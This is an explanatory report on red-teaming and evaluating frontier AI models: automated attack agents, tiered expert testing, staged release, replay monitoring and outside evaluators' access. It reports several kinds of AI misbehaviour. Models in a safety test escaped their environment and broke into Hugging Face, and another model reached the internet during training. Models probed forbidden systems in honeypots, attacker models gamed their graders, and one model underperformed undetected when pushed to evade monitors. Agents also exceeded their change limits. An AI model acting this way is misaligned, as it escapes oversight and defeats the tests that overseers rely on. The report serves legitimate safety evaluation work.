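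Dreadnode reports a success rate of 85%. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the answers. The 85% matches the 573 "findings" on Dreadnode's platform divided by the 674 attacks, but many of those findings were not successes in the usual sense. The judge's verdicts give a different picture:

| Judge's verdict | Attacks | Counted as findings |
|---|---|---|
| Full jailbreak | 401 | 401 |
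| Partial compliance | 20 | 20 |
| Refusal | 253 | 152 |
| Total | 674 | 573 |

Dreadnode doesn't publish the last column, but it can be worked out from the published totals. If every full or partial success counted as a finding, the other 152 findings must have been refusals, and the platform rated exactly 152 findings as low severity. Full jailbreaks made up 59.5% of the attacks, which is still a poor result for Llama 4 Scout. A developer comparing Llama 4 Scout with another model would need to know which of the two rates was being used.

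The time saving is harder to assess because nobody timed a person doing the same job. Dheekonda and colleagues say that manual work takes weeks, mostly because testers have to write and connect the software for each attack. Their agent removes much of that labour. But they acknowledge that the three hours covered only a few kinds of attack and harm, and that a full assessment takes days. They also didn't compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's.

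Another frequently quoted figure is even less certain. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, estimate that their system saves 3.9 hours of human labour for each weakness that experts confirm. They don't show how they calculated this or say whether they subtracted the time experts spent checking and scoring the findings. They also report that the system found weaknesses 3.9 times as fast as people did, which is the ratio of the two totals, 47 and 12. The matching numbers may be a coincidence, but without the calculation, a developer can't use the labour figure to plan staffing.

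### People and machines on the same targets

Wei and colleagues gave three AI safety experts and their own system the same number of queries to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The experts confirmed 47 weaknesses found by the system and 12 they had found themselves. The system found more in all six categories of risk. In one category, misleading reasoning, it found five and the experts found none.

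Some of these weaknesses are questionable. For example, the researchers counted made-up personal details as leaks of private data because the details looked realistic. Giving people and software the same number of queries also favors software, since people may need time to think more than another attempt. In most real campaigns, expert hours are scarcer than queries.

Wei and colleagues don't say how many weaknesses were found by both the system and the experts. If the system found all 12 weaknesses the experts found, the experts added nothing, and the total was 47. If it found none of them, the total was 59, and dropping the experts would have lost a fifth of the known problems. A developer needs to know the overlap to decide whether it still needs both.

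Overlap would also help to estimate what both sides missed. Biologists do this with animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many turn up in a second catch. For two independent searches, the estimated total is

total = (found by people × found by the system) / found by both

If both had found six of the same weaknesses, the estimate would be 12 × 47 / 6 = 94. Together they would have found 53, leaving about 41 undiscovered. The true number would probably be higher, because people and software both tend to find the easy weaknesses first, which raises the overlap.

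OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post announcing the system, reports a much wider gap, with GPT-Red succeeding in 84% of the scenarios from a prompt-injection competition and the human competitors in 13%. Both attacked GPT-5.1, and none of the scenarios came from GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red did better partly because it could test drafts on the target. The untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better once it could practise.

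The organisers had also chosen the scenarios and goals in advance. This makes the test fair, but it leaves out some of the most valuable work in red-teaming, which is noticing a danger that nobody had listed. Wallace and colleagues say that people may still find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't generate, but their experiment doesn't test this.

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, had far more data but less control over it. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 security puzzles that Dreadnode hosts online. Most players typed their attacks by hand, but some wrote programs to send them. Players who used any automation on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. On some puzzles that needed creative reasoning, players who succeeded by hand were about five times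 as fast as those who succeeded with automation.

The players chose their own methods, so the difference may reflect who they were. Someone who can write an attack program probably knows more about security than the average visitor and may also be more determined. How the researchers sorted the sessions may also have widened the gap. They first labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual and any with more than 1,000 as automated, so a person who lost interest after three messages counted as a manual failure.

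The "automated" group also included people who switched between programs and manual attempts on the same puzzle. They made up more than half of the group and succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who used only programs. People may have combined the methods on the puzzles they found hardest, so the gap doesn't show that human involvement made automation worse. Researchers would have to assign players to methods at random to find out whether it did.

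### What automation leaves for experts

Automation comes closest to removing the expert bottleneck where a program can check whether an attack worked. For example, no specialist was needed to tell whether the vending machine had changed its price. GPT-Red has had less training on long conversations, images and attempts to get forbidden information. For those, OpenAI scores an answer by how close it comes to the most harmful possible answer, so someone has to know what that answer would contain.

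In biology, even a detailed marking guide may not be enough. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial suggested that answers that look good on paper may not help a novice much in practice. An automated tester could produce many convincing protocols without showing whether any of them would work for a novice.

After red-teaming 100 generative AI products, Microsoft also concluded that human oversight remains indispensable, although automation increases coverage, as Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari report in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). This is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement. The evidence is stronger for some of the specific problems that people are supposed to solve.

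AI attackers learn to exploit mistakes in their graders. In one of OpenAI's experiments, the target's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the grading program treated the Chinese characters as a violation, so the attacker got its reward although the target had done nothing harmful. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly used tricks like this. In Dreadnode's case, one model both wrote the attacks and judged the answers, a weakness it shared with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 test.

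Separate graders and attackers can reveal such errors. Padmakumar and colleagues' results are more convincing because the detectors in their final test differed from the judge in training. OpenAI's rerun of human attacks is also useful evidence because GPT-Red hadn't written them. But separate systems trained on similar data can still miss the same errors. An expert in the subject who checks some of the answers may notice them.

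Automated testers also tend to repeat themselves. Wei and colleagues tried to prevent this with rules that forced their system to vary its attacks and cover all six categories of risk. Without the coverage rule, the system found nearly as many weaknesses (44 instead of 47), but in only two of the categories. A developer that looked only at the total would hardly have noticed the narrower coverage.

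Human material makes a large difference to how many weaknesses AI testers find. When Wei and colleagues removed the starting examples, which they had collected from research papers and databases of known weaknesses, their system found 28 weaknesses instead of 47 and covered four categories. This is good evidence that examples help, but the researchers didn't test whether new examples from experts would work better than published ones. AI testers can also do more than copy people. GPT-Red's development produced a type of attack that was new to its creators and succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Another research group discovered it independently at about the same time.

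Some models refuse to act as attackers because their developers trained them not to help with harmful requests. OpenAI can avoid this by using internal versions that don't refuse, but outside evaluators may not have access to them. Padmakumar and colleagues show that further training can turn a small model with ordinary safety training into an effective attacker. This suggests that outside evaluators could do the same with open models, which anyone can retrain, but it doesn't help those who want to use the most capable commercial models and can reach them only through the developer's interface.

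The last problem is the number of findings. Clarke expects analysis, rather than writing attacks, to become the limit on what experts can do. A single ARES run produces 40 conversations, which would take an expert ten hours to read at 15 minutes each. That is as long as the shortest testing window Clarke mentions. Dreadnode's three-hour test produced 421 full or partial successes, which would take about 105 hours to read at the same rate.

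Developers can reduce this work by grouping similar findings. Expert labels on a random sample can correct the estimated overall failure rate, but they don't show which of the remaining findings are real. ARES sorts conversations by score so that experts can start with the worst, which score highest. Experts also need to spend some time on low-scoring conversations, in case the rater missed something.

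## Choosing which releases get expert testing, and learning from real use

Experts don't have time to examine every version of every model, so a developer has to choose which versions they see. In tiered testing, the developer runs automated tests on every version and brings in experts only when a result crosses a set threshold. This can save most of the experts' time, but if a dangerous version passes the automated tests, the developer may release it without expert review.

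### What the companies' rules say

Leading developers publish rules for when a model needs closer examination. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as it stood in 2025.

| Company | What triggers a closer assessment | How often | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A worrying automated result, or a request from its Safety Advisory Group | Automated tests before every covered release | Company leadership, on the group's advice |
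| Anthropic | A model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has publicly analysed | A report on all public models every three to six months, plus extra analyses when triggered | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | An early-warning test that reaches an alert threshold | Regularly, with no fixed interval | Internal governance councils |

OpenAI's rules are the closest to the tiered scheme described above. They cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the High level in one of these areas needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI's automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, have preset score thresholds that suggest a model may have reached a level. The Safety Advisory Group, made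 up of leaders from across the company, reviews the results and can order a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or tests by an outside organisation. The group can also accept a result as it stands, or ask for more evidence even if no score has reached its threshold.

Astra went through both tiers. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, a post from 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level, based on internal tests and expert assessments from the previous few days. Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level on 1 September, 25 days after the first warning.

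Anthropic's policy is based more on a schedule. Its regular Risk Reports cover all its public models together, so a new release doesn't automatically get one. It publishes a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, must also approve the report.

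More frequent testing isn't always better. Anthropic used to require tests every three months, and in 2024 it finished one round three days late because its staff wanted to get better performance out of the model. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests (Anthropic, 2026).

Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below the level of concern to leave time to prepare. In its first framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning, but the 2025 version gave no such figures. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that the company combines automated safety tests with manual red-teaming by specialist teams.

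All three companies leave themselves a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' rules against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Many rules used phrases such as "may consider", and it was often unclear who had the final say. The paper scored earlier versions of some of these rules and judged only the documents, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse. The wording can still have legal consequences, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A regulator could more easily check compliance with a rule that required expert testing at a stated score than with one that applied to "significantly more capable" models, because a company can argue about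 what that phrase means.

### What a screen saves and what it misses

Suppose a developer produces 20 versions in a year and two of them are dangerous. Its automated screen flags 90% of dangerous versions and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. On average, the number of versions it sends to experts each year is

2 × 0.9 + 18 × 0.2 = 5.4

Anthropic estimates that testing takes 100 hours for each risk area, so testing one area on these versions takes 540 hours instead of 2,000. But the screen misses one dangerous version in ten, or about one every five years. Experts also miss some, and if they recognise 80% of the dangerous versions they see, the two stages together catch 72%.

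The developer can move the line. The next table assumes that the scores of harmless and dangerous versions follow bell curves of equal width.

| Dangerous versions flagged | Harmless versions flagged | Versions sent to experts each year | Dangerous versions the screen misses in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 3.4 | 4 |
| 90% | 20% | 5.4 | 2 |
| 95% | 32% | 7.6 | 1 |
| 99% | 58% | 12.4 | 0.2 |

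Raising the share of dangerous versions flagged from 90% to 95% takes about 220 more expert hours a year, or roughly 2,200 hours for each extra dangerous version flagged. Going from 95% to 99% requires about 6,000 hours for each one. That may be a good use of time if the danger is a biological weapon, but not if it is an occasional rude answer. Developers should therefore set a lower threshold for expert testing when the potential harm is irreversible.

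Screening for several risks also delays more releases. If a developer screens for five risks and the false alarms are independent, 67% of harmless versions will set off at least one alarm. The expert hours for each risk stay the same, but most releases would need some expert attention before launch.

These figures assume that the screen catches 90% of dangerous versions, and a developer can't measure that rate from two dangerous versions a year. The developer would have to test the screen, as it would a red team, on models it already knows to be dangerous. Even if the screen caught 18 out of 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would run from 68% to 99%.

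The screen also finds only the dangers it tests for. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on plans to look for unknown risks. A developer could have experts explore a random tenth of the versions that pass the screen. In the example, this would catch a missed dangerous version only about once in 50 years. But the experts might notice new kinds of failure, and the developer could then add tests for them to the screen.

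### When small updates add up

OpenAI's rules cover every frontier model it plans to release, and any significant change to how people can use an existing one, such as letting customers fine-tune it. They cover a smaller update only if it causes an unexpectedly large increase in the model's capabilities. If OpenAI found a model to be below the High level, new models it makes by compressing, fine-tuning or distilling that model (training a smaller one to imitate it) normally need no extra safety measures.

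This is usually sensible, since a compressed copy rarely gains dangerous skills. But a company can't notice an unexpected rise without testing, so it should run at least the cheapest automated tests on every version.

Small gains can also add up. Suppose a developer calls in experts when a model scores at least five points higher than the version before it. Ten updates that each add four points would raise the score by 40 without triggering a review. If the developer instead compared each update with the last version that experts had examined, the second update would trigger one. Anthropic's rule partly does this, because it compares a new model with those whose risks the company has already analysed in public. But an analysis in a system card counts, so even a brief analysis could raise the baseline without new expert testing.

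The same underlying model can also become riskier in a different product. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with more computing power for each answer. OpenAI generally treated GPT-5.5's safety results as strong evidence about Pro, and tested Pro separately only where it judged that the extra computing power could affect the risks. This avoids a lot of repeated work, but OpenAI has to decide where the risks might differ before it has Pro's results. Experts can save time by concentrating on what has changed, such as a new tool or permission to spend a user's money.

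### Testing before anyone outside has access

During a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote afterwards that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He argued that a capable model with harmful aims could do damage while its developer was still training or testing it. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

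Anthropic similarly judges in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) are less likely to cause a catastrophe through outside use than through use inside the company. A model that helps write its successors' code may have opportunities that an ordinary customer would never give it.

Hobbhahn's claim is too broad for deliberate misuse, though. Criminals can't use an unreleased model unless someone steals it, so withholding release is still an important barrier. Developers can do much of their testing of whether a model helps with biological weapons shortly before launch. But they need to know whether it can attack computer systems, and whether it stays within set limits, before they give it access to their own systems.

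Developers have started to test earlier. OpenAI did not let staff use Astra until it had passed alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. The company then restricted the model's use for an initial period. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Anthropic reviews models before internal deployment. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help develop later ones. The delay is mainly meant to slow AI's improvement of itself, but it also gives testers two weeks to find problems.

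Earlier testing could nearly double the experts' work. If four of the 20 versions come from major training runs, and the developer screens each run five times during training and once more before internal use, that adds 24 screens. Even if none of these unfinished models is dangerous, false alarms would send 4.8 of them to experts, on top of the original 5.4. Several alarms from one run may have the same cause, which would reduce the work. But an unfinished model may change so quickly that the experts' findings are soon out of date.

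Automated monitoring can do more of the routine work. OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to larger models, which can alert staff. This adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors.

OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying its records of the Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the attack and knew what to look for.

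A new incident in September was a better test. A model in training reached the internet through a network fault. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. A developer that tests during training therefore has to plan for long interruptions as well as the experts' time.

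### Partners, staged release and monitoring

Nearly 200 early-access partners gave OpenAI feedback on real uses of GPT-5.5 before its release. Such partners are good at noticing when an agent has misunderstood a task or changed the wrong file. But they mostly want the product to work, so they have little reason to attack its safeguards.

In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first, then to more people through Daybreak Blue, a programme for those who defend computer systems. OpenAI expected the safeguards to block some legitimate work at first, and planned to adjust them.

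Releasing a model to a small share of users first limits how many people a failure can affect. Suppose a model causes harm in one of every 100,000 conversations, and people would have 100 million conversations with it a day at full release. A full release would cause 1,000 harmful conversations a day, while a release to 1% of users would cause ten. If the developer took three days to notice and fix the problem, the totals would be 3,000 and 30. A much smaller trial might miss the problem. If 1,000 testers had 20 conversations each, there would be an 82% chance that none of them encountered it.

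A staged release works only if the developer notices the failures. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested a monitor that rates coding agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI's staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. The monitor was very good at recognising familiar problems. When it read 21 real transcripts that people had rated 3, it correctly flagged them in 97.6% of readings.

OpenAI then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions in turn, to test how it would handle unfamiliar kinds. The monitor still rated 95% of the level-3 cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. Many serious but unfamiliar failures might therefore never have reached a person. OpenAI said it was developing extra stages to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings.

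### Replaying real tasks

A developer can learn from past use without giving anyone the new model. OpenAI does this in three steps:

1. **Choose real work.** Staff select recent conversations or coding sessions. They remove identifying details from users' conversations.
2. **Replace the answer.** They stop each one at a chosen point and have the new model continue from there.
3. **Grade the result.** An automated monitor rates what the new model does, and staff can compare it with what the older model does from the same point.

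OpenAI replayed ordinary ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 writing new replies, and estimated that 0.056% of those replies might break its harassment rules before any outside filters were applied. Experts testing by hand could easily miss a problem this rare, or spend hundreds of hours looking for it.

Coding sessions are harder to replay because an agent's actions change files and other systems. OpenAI built a simulator that supplied realistic tool responses, using the original code and a record of the original session. It then asked another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to tell a real session from a simulated one. The model was right 52.5% of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

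In the replay, GPT-5.5 appeared to misbehave slightly more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking, but nearly all the extra cases were minor. People who reviewed the flagged sessions found that GPT-5.5 sometimes ignored limits on what it could change, treated existing work as its own, or took action when the user had only asked a question. An expert testing whether the model would help with weapons would probably not have noticed these problems.

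For Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but the difference could easily be due to chance if there were only a few flags. In the GPT-5.5 replay, only 0.01% of cases reached level 3, which would be about five cases in 54,000. By the rule of three, misbehaviour that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still happen as often as once in 18,000.

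Replay also lags behind real use, because its tasks come from what people asked an older model to do. Users may give a more capable model harder work and more freedom. In the GPT-5.5 replay, the monitor graded only the final turn, so the test could miss harm that develops over many later steps. OpenAI's replays of GPT-5.4 didn't fully match that model's behaviour in real use, and the company acknowledges that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. Outside evaluators usually can't use the method unless a developer gives them access to private conversations.

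### When a model recognises the test

Developers use realistic tasks partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models were starting to learn when evaluators were testing them, which made it hard to know how they would behave otherwise.

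Evaluation awareness could also defeat tiered testing. If a model recognized the automated screen as a test and deliberately did badly on it, the developer might never send the model to experts. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being caught, but this doesn't show that it would do so without being told to. If testers can't overcome this kind of underperformance, OpenAI's framework recommends assuming a higher score than the one measured.

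In 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra with "honeypots", tests that give a model a tempting chance to break the rules. It built them from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The result is hard to interpret because Astra may be better behaved or better at recognising a trap. OpenAI later added a warning to Astra's system card that an absence of failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

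Evaluators can look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI calls reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored "verbalized metagaming", and calls it "oversight gaming" if the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. But a model may recognise a test without writing about it. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there, so a lower count of verbalized metagaming wouldn't show that Astra was less aware of being tested. Anthropic's Risk Report also lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

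Replay removes many of the clues that a session is a test, because the requests and unfinished work come from real people. The 52.5% result suggests that the simulated tools are also fairly convincing. But that test measured whether GPT-5.4 Thinking could tell two sessions apart, and a more capable model might detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed. To measure the problem directly, OpenAI would need to determine whether the model under test believed the session was real.

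Replay also can't fully distinguish good behaviour from well-hidden misbehaviour. If the monitor relied partly on Astra's written reasoning, flags could have fallen partly because that reasoning revealed less. Ordinary coding sessions also rarely give a model an opportunity to attack another company. Developers could add such opportunities to replayed sessions, which would look more natural than a typical honeypot, although the model might still detect that it was being tested. For now, replay provides good evidence about everyday misbehaviour but much weaker evidence about rare, serious harm.

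### The risk to users

The main objection to learning after release is that it exposes people to failures the developer hasn't found. Most users haven't agreed to take part in a safety test, and some people at risk, such as the targets of a scam, may not use the model. Developers could also use the promise of monitoring as an excuse to skip expensive tests before launch.

This is a good argument against releasing a model early to learn from it, but not against monitoring. Testers can't find every failure in advance, and a developer that released the same model without monitoring would expose just as many people and learn less. A small first release and a quick fix can keep the harm low for mistakes that people can correct.

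The objection is much stronger for irreversible harms. A developer needs to find out whether its safeguards are inadequate before a biological attack succeeds. Before each release, it could list the failures it is willing to discover in use and require expert testing for all others, even if the automated screen finds nothing.

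## Time, access and safe test environments

In July 2026, outside evaluators told Axios that they were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share one connection to the model with other testers and hit the developer's traffic cap before they could finish a large test. Hiring more evaluators doesn't extend the deadline, and if they share a connection, each tester can run fewer queries.

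### What a few days allow

Suppose a connection can process 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute, and each run of an agent test uses 5 million. Five days of continuous use would allow 2,880 runs. Four groups sharing these equally would get 720 runs each, and eight groups would get 360. If each group has 100 tasks, it can attempt each task about seven times when there are four groups, but only three or four times when there are eight. A model that completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten would have a 48% chance of failing seven attempts in a row, and a 73% chance of failing three in a row. Adding groups might bring new ideas about what to test, but each group would be more likely to miss a rare success.

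At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the 2,880 runs would cost $72,000. If the tasks were ten times as long, the same number of runs would cost $720,000 and take 50 days.

Some tests also need expensive material. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, built from serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, he would have to buy information about the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying 41, the number in ExploitBench, would cost roughly $2 million to $4 million, not including the cost of running the test.

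Even a well-funded evaluator needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its list of updates. It takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this explained the short windows, limited connections and expensive tests.

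*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR had three weeks with GPT-5. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses in one to three weeks, because they have to rely on existing tools and seldom have time to design a new test or repeat one that went wrong.

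Three weeks can be enough for a narrow question, though. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had found several new weaknesses after spending three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October, it reported similar results from a three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. Each exercise examined a specific set of defences, which is a much smaller job than finding out everything a new model can do.

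### Access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers. They may also see the model's written reasoning, test a version without trained refusals or switch off its filters. Grey-box access also shows them part of how the model produces an answer, such as the probability it gives each word, and lets them fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access gives them access to all of the model's internal activity and to the filters themselves.

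Evaluators who can see a model's word probabilities can directly calculate the chance of a particular dangerous sentence, as Jones and colleagues did in their forecasts. This can save a lot of time compared with sampling thousands of answers. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model's refusals hide. With white-box access, evaluators can also look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming.

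Information about the model helps evaluators interpret their results. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds: what was in the training data, how the developer has set up the released product, the results of the developer's own tests, and how the safeguards work. For example, if a model can't answer a dangerous question, evaluators with access to the developer's standing instructions can check whether it was told to hold back. With full transcripts of the developer's tests, they might also discover that a reassuring score came from a badly designed test.

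The paper combines these into three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers, written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also word probabilities, fine-tuning and filter responses | Also operating settings and detailed methods of the developer's tests | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
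| AL3 | Also all internal activity and direct access to filters | Also details of the training data, full test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

One kind of access can partly make up for a lack of another. A company that can't give evaluators four weeks could give them the model's word probabilities, so that they need fewer attempts. But extensive documentation is of little use to evaluators who have only five days to read it and run their tests. Some flaws, such as a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, are very hard to find from the model's answers alone, even with complete documentation.

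Charnock and colleagues say AL1 corresponds to current best practice, but the one-week tests they describe are much shorter than AL1's 20 business days. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 were also about five business days short. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers. That seems right for the technical part, since companies have previously offered outsiders fine-tuning and word probabilities, but finding the time may be harder. The levels are based on public information, so some evaluators may already get more access than the paper suggests.

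The evidence that evaluators find more with white-box access comes from models whose weights anyone can download. The same would plausibly be true of the leading commercial models, but in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tested one this way.

### Why developers hold back

Developers have good reasons to restrict some kinds of access. An evaluator given a version of the model that never refuses could misuse it, and a leaked list of a filter's weaknesses would help attackers. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design to a competitor. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

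Attackers can also target evaluators' computers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses to access public models, and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer that shares unreleased models with several evaluators depends on the security of each one.

Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions from other industries. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators use it through a controlled connection, or have them read sensitive documents on site. It can also set their accounts to expire and record what they open. These measures take staff time, which is one reason developers limit access. A single contact person and standard terms would save some of that time, because the two sides wouldn't have to negotiate every engagement from the beginning.

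Secrecy is a much weaker reason for short windows, because evaluators with black-box access learn few additional trade secrets in their fourth week. The main drawback of a longer window is that it delays release. A window of 20 business days lasts four weeks, and OpenAI launched two models in September 2026. The developer may also change the model while outsiders are testing it, so their results may not describe the released version. The developer could reduce the delay by starting outside tests earlier and having evaluators repeat the most important ones on the final version.

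The hardest disputes involve information that is both a trade secret and evidence about risk. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaks. A reader can't tell whether a redacted paragraph protects a training method or hides a problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, therefore states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This lets readers rely on METR's judgment of the redactions instead of the companies'.

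### Legal requirements and assurance levels

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are expected to give evaluators adequate staff, resources and time. Charnock and colleagues report that, under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Evaluators should also get the model's standing instructions, training data and earlier test results where relevant. But the Code does not precisely define "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that their three levels of access are only one interpretation.

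Illinois is due to require annual audits from 2028, but most outside testing in the United States still depends on companies' promises. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the pledge as voluntary and notes that evaluators have no uniform rules. A company could therefore keep its pledge by hiring a small team for a narrow task.

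Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a more demanding system, in which independent auditors use confidential information to check a company's safety claims and practices. Auditors would examine how the company makes decisions, protects its models from theft and uses AI internally, as well as the models themselves. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can provide:

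- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems.
- **AAL-2** requires more confidential information and less trust in the company's statements, and covers risks across the whole organisation.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** would take still less on trust. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

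Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. They say the upper two levels aren't yet feasible and want developers, governments and charities to fund research and pilots.

If a law required AAL-2 tomorrow, there wouldn't be enough auditors to meet the demand. Brundage and colleagues want to expand the profession quickly without lowering its standards. Their plan includes accreditation for auditors, an oversight body like the one that supervises financial auditors in the United States, and legal protection for those who follow good practice. Insurers and government buyers could increase demand. Several of the people behind the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would be obvious candidates for the new work. This is a reason to have someone else set the standards, though it doesn't make their case wrong.

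Audits also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model or its software can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold. METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report came out on 20 October and 5 November 2026. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. The reviews may still be useful, since company practices change more slowly than models, but METR had to evaluate the new model separately.

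### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman then pledged to do the same, with "employee-like access". Evaluators inside a company can follow a model through training and ask staff why they made a decision. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier.

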